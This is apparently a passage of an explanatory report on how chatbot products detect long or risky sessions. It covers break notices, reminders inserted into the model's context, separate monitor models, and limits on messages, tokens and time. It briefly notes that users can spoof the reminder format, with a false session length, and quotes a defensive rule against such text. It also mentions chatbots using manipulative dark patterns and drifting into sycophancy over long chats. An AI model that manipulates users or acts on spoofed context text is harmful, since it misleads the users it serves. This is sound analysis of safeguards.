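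So a notice may work better if it tells people something they don't already know. A user absorbed in a conversation may well not know that three hours have passed, which favours break reminders that state how long it has been. ChatGPT's pop-up mentions only "a while". The trial didn't test this, though, and one discussion of a policy is very different from months of talking to a companion chatbot.

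The trial also shows that asking people whether they noticed a reminder is unreliable. In the group with no label, 29.5% said they had seen one. Among those who saw a notice, 97.8% correctly recalled the AI label, but only 79.1% recalled the disclosure of intent.

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study media and health, argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that reminding users a chatbot isn't human could also do harm. They worry that the reminders could worsen distress in people who are already isolated, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. Campos-Castillo told The Independent that some users confide in a chatbot precisely because it isn't human, since they believe it won't judge them or turn a school or workplace against them. Reminding these users that it isn't human could then encourage the attachment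 that lawmakers want to prevent.

The paper presents an argument and does not report an experiment. According to Michigan State University (2026), it calls for research to find the best wording and to test how reminders affect emotional dependence. Its main objection doesn't apply to a notice that only states how long a session has lasted, although a lonely user might also react badly to a suggestion to leave.

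### Reminders inserted into the model's context

Software can also add the reminder to the model's input and leave it to the model whether and when to mention a break.

Developers can buy or download tools that track length outside the model. Pydantic's programming library, for example, can insert a sentence such as "Stay focused on the original request" on every fifth request to the model. It counts requests within one run of an agent, not across the user's whole session. Developers can add another condition, such as a time limit.

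Anthropic does something similar in its own chat product, where it attaches a "long_conversation_reminder" to the end of the user's message (*Claude Opus 4.6 system prompts*, 2026). The reminder is meant to help Claude keep to its instructions in long conversations, and Claude should follow it when relevant and otherwise continue as normal. It is therefore meant to counter the decline of trained behavior over many turns, not to remind users to take breaks. The prompt, dated November 9, 2026, doesn't include the reminder's wording or the conversation length that triggers it.

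Users discovered earlier wording by reading it in Claude's displayed reasoning. Fitzgerald's *The Long Conversation Problem* quotes instructions to skip praise, examine the user's theories critically and watch for signs of mania or psychosis. None of the quoted passages mentions the length of the chat or suggests a break.

Fitzgerald, a writer on AI and design, argues that safety measures should stay out of sight because users who see these instructions feel watched and judged. Fitzgerald's other main objection is that the reminder appears whatever the conversation is about and makes a friendly collaborator suspicious and critical. One user Fitzgerald quotes complained that every long chat had become a discussion of the reminders.

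The article is a polemic with no data on how many users had this experience. Hiding the text would also not address the second objection, because Claude's tone would still change partway through, but without explanation. Giving the instruction from the start would be a better way to avoid the sudden change. The November prompt for Opus 4.6 does this with the advice on mania and psychosis, including it in nearly the same words among the standing instructions.

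Users can also easily imitate a reminder that appears in their message by typing text in the same format. The prompt therefore tells Claude to be cautious with any such text that pushes against its values, and adds that Anthropic never sends reminders that loosen its restrictions. That rule wouldn't help much against a false figure, because a user who typed "session length: 5 minutes" in the right format would not be asking Claude to break any rule.

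The larger weakness of an inserted reminder is that the model still has to act on it correctly. The model no longer has to measure the session itself, but in TASC, the test of timing rules, models often gave the wrong advice even when the prompt stated the time.

### A separate model that reads the transcript

The software can instead send the transcript to another model or to a classifier, which sorts text into categories. OpenAI uses this kind of check on content, and reported in October 2025 that it had begun to reroute sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones.

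*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a research tool that alerts the user instead. Its classifier monitors a chat for five kinds of "dark pattern", tactics that manipulate the user. When it detects one, an on-screen companion goes into "Barking Mode", shows the name of the suspected tactic and prompts the user to reflect on that turn. The researchers tried the tool in chats of 15 and 13 turns, which are too short to show how well such a classifier works late in a long session.

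The second model can be a copy of the one in the chat and still count as an external monitor, because the common-cause problem comes from the conversation as well as the network's weights. The copy starts with an empty context and receives the transcript as something to assess. It hasn't spent 200 turns agreeing with the user and has no reply to write. Software decides when it runs, so the chat model doesn't have to remember to check.

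The copy also gets a direct question, and the models in TASC were far better at answering direct questions than at noticing a timing problem unprompted. The software can supply the exact number of messages and hours with the question, so the copy doesn't have to count them.

A fresh copy of a model still has some of the original's weaknesses. If training has left the model unable to recognize a certain kind of delusion, the copy will miss it too, though a model from another company might catch it. A long transcript can also make the copy less accurate. Sending only the last ten exchanges avoids this, but might hide a change that happened over hours.

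The checks moderately increase the number of tokens read. If the copy reads the whole transcript after every tenth exchange of the example chat, it has read 20,000 + 40,000 + 60,000 + 80,000 + 100,000 = 300,000 tokens by exchange 50. The chat model has read about 2.5 million by then, so the checks add 12%. If the copy reads only the latest ten exchanges each time, they add 4%. The loss of privacy may be a greater drawback, since a second system now reads what the user wrote.

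| Design | Detects | Misses | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter that shows a notice | Exact messages, tokens and hours | What the chat is about | The user |
| Counter that inserts a reminder | The same figures, which the model can weigh against the content | Cases where the model ignores the reminder | The chat model |
| Separate model or classifier | Warning signs in the text, plus any figures the software supplies | Signs outside the text it receives, and blind spots from its training | Whoever gets the result: the user, another model or staff |

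A developer can combine the counter with the separate model. The counter takes almost no compute, so it can run first and trigger the model to check the conversation for problems.

### Two chats and three limits

Suppose one user sends 25 messages over three hours. Each message is about 250 tokens and gets a 500-token reply, so the conversation totals 18,750 tokens. Another user sends 300 messages in 50 minutes, or one every ten seconds. Messages sent that fast have to be short. If each is 5 tokens and gets a 20-token reply, the conversation totals 7,500 tokens. The table applies the limits from the monitor above to both conversations.

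| Limit | 25 messages in 3 hours | 300 messages in 50 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 user messages | Not reached | Reached after about 8 minutes |
| 100,000 tokens | Not reached | Not reached |
| 3 hours | Reached at the end | Not reached |

Each chat is flagged by either the message limit or the clock, but not both, and the token limit flags neither chat. Lowering the token limit to 10,000 would flag the slow chat at exchange 14 but still miss the fast one. It would also flag a chat after one message if the user pasted in a 500-page book and asked for a summary.

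These results don't show whether either user is in trouble. The 300 messages could come from a student practising Spanish vocabulary with one-word answers, or from someone repeatedly seeking the same reassurance. The 25 messages could come from a cook asking questions while a stew is in the oven, or from someone rewriting a message to a former partner at two in the morning.

How much this matters depends on what happens at the limit. The cook can dismiss an unnecessary pop-up with one click. A hard limit is more disruptive. If the cook were 15 and using a companion chatbot, California's one-hour default would end the session after about eight messages, while the stew was still in the oven. The student's 50-minute drill would finish before the limit. Lawmakers may accept such results for children because a time limit doesn't require anyone to read and judge the child's messages.

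### Users who open a new chat

If the slow user opens a new chat after every five messages, the three hours become five chats of about 36 minutes, and a counter tied to a single chat never reaches any of the limits. The user may not be trying to avoid the limits, since products sometimes recommend a new chat. For example, the message for input that is too long in Anthropic's *Understand Claude error messages* suggests "starting a new conversation" as one solution.

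The monitor at the start of this section keeps its record by account, so a new chat doesn't reset it. California's two-hour daily limit similarly adds up a child's time on all of an operator's companion chatbots. But the one-hour limit applies to a session with "a companion chatbot", so a child might get another hour by switching to a different character on the same app, if each character counts as a separate chatbot.

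An account-wide clock doesn't count time the user spends on a second account or in another company's app. A phone's screen-time controls can add up the hours spent in several apps, but they don't count time on a laptop.
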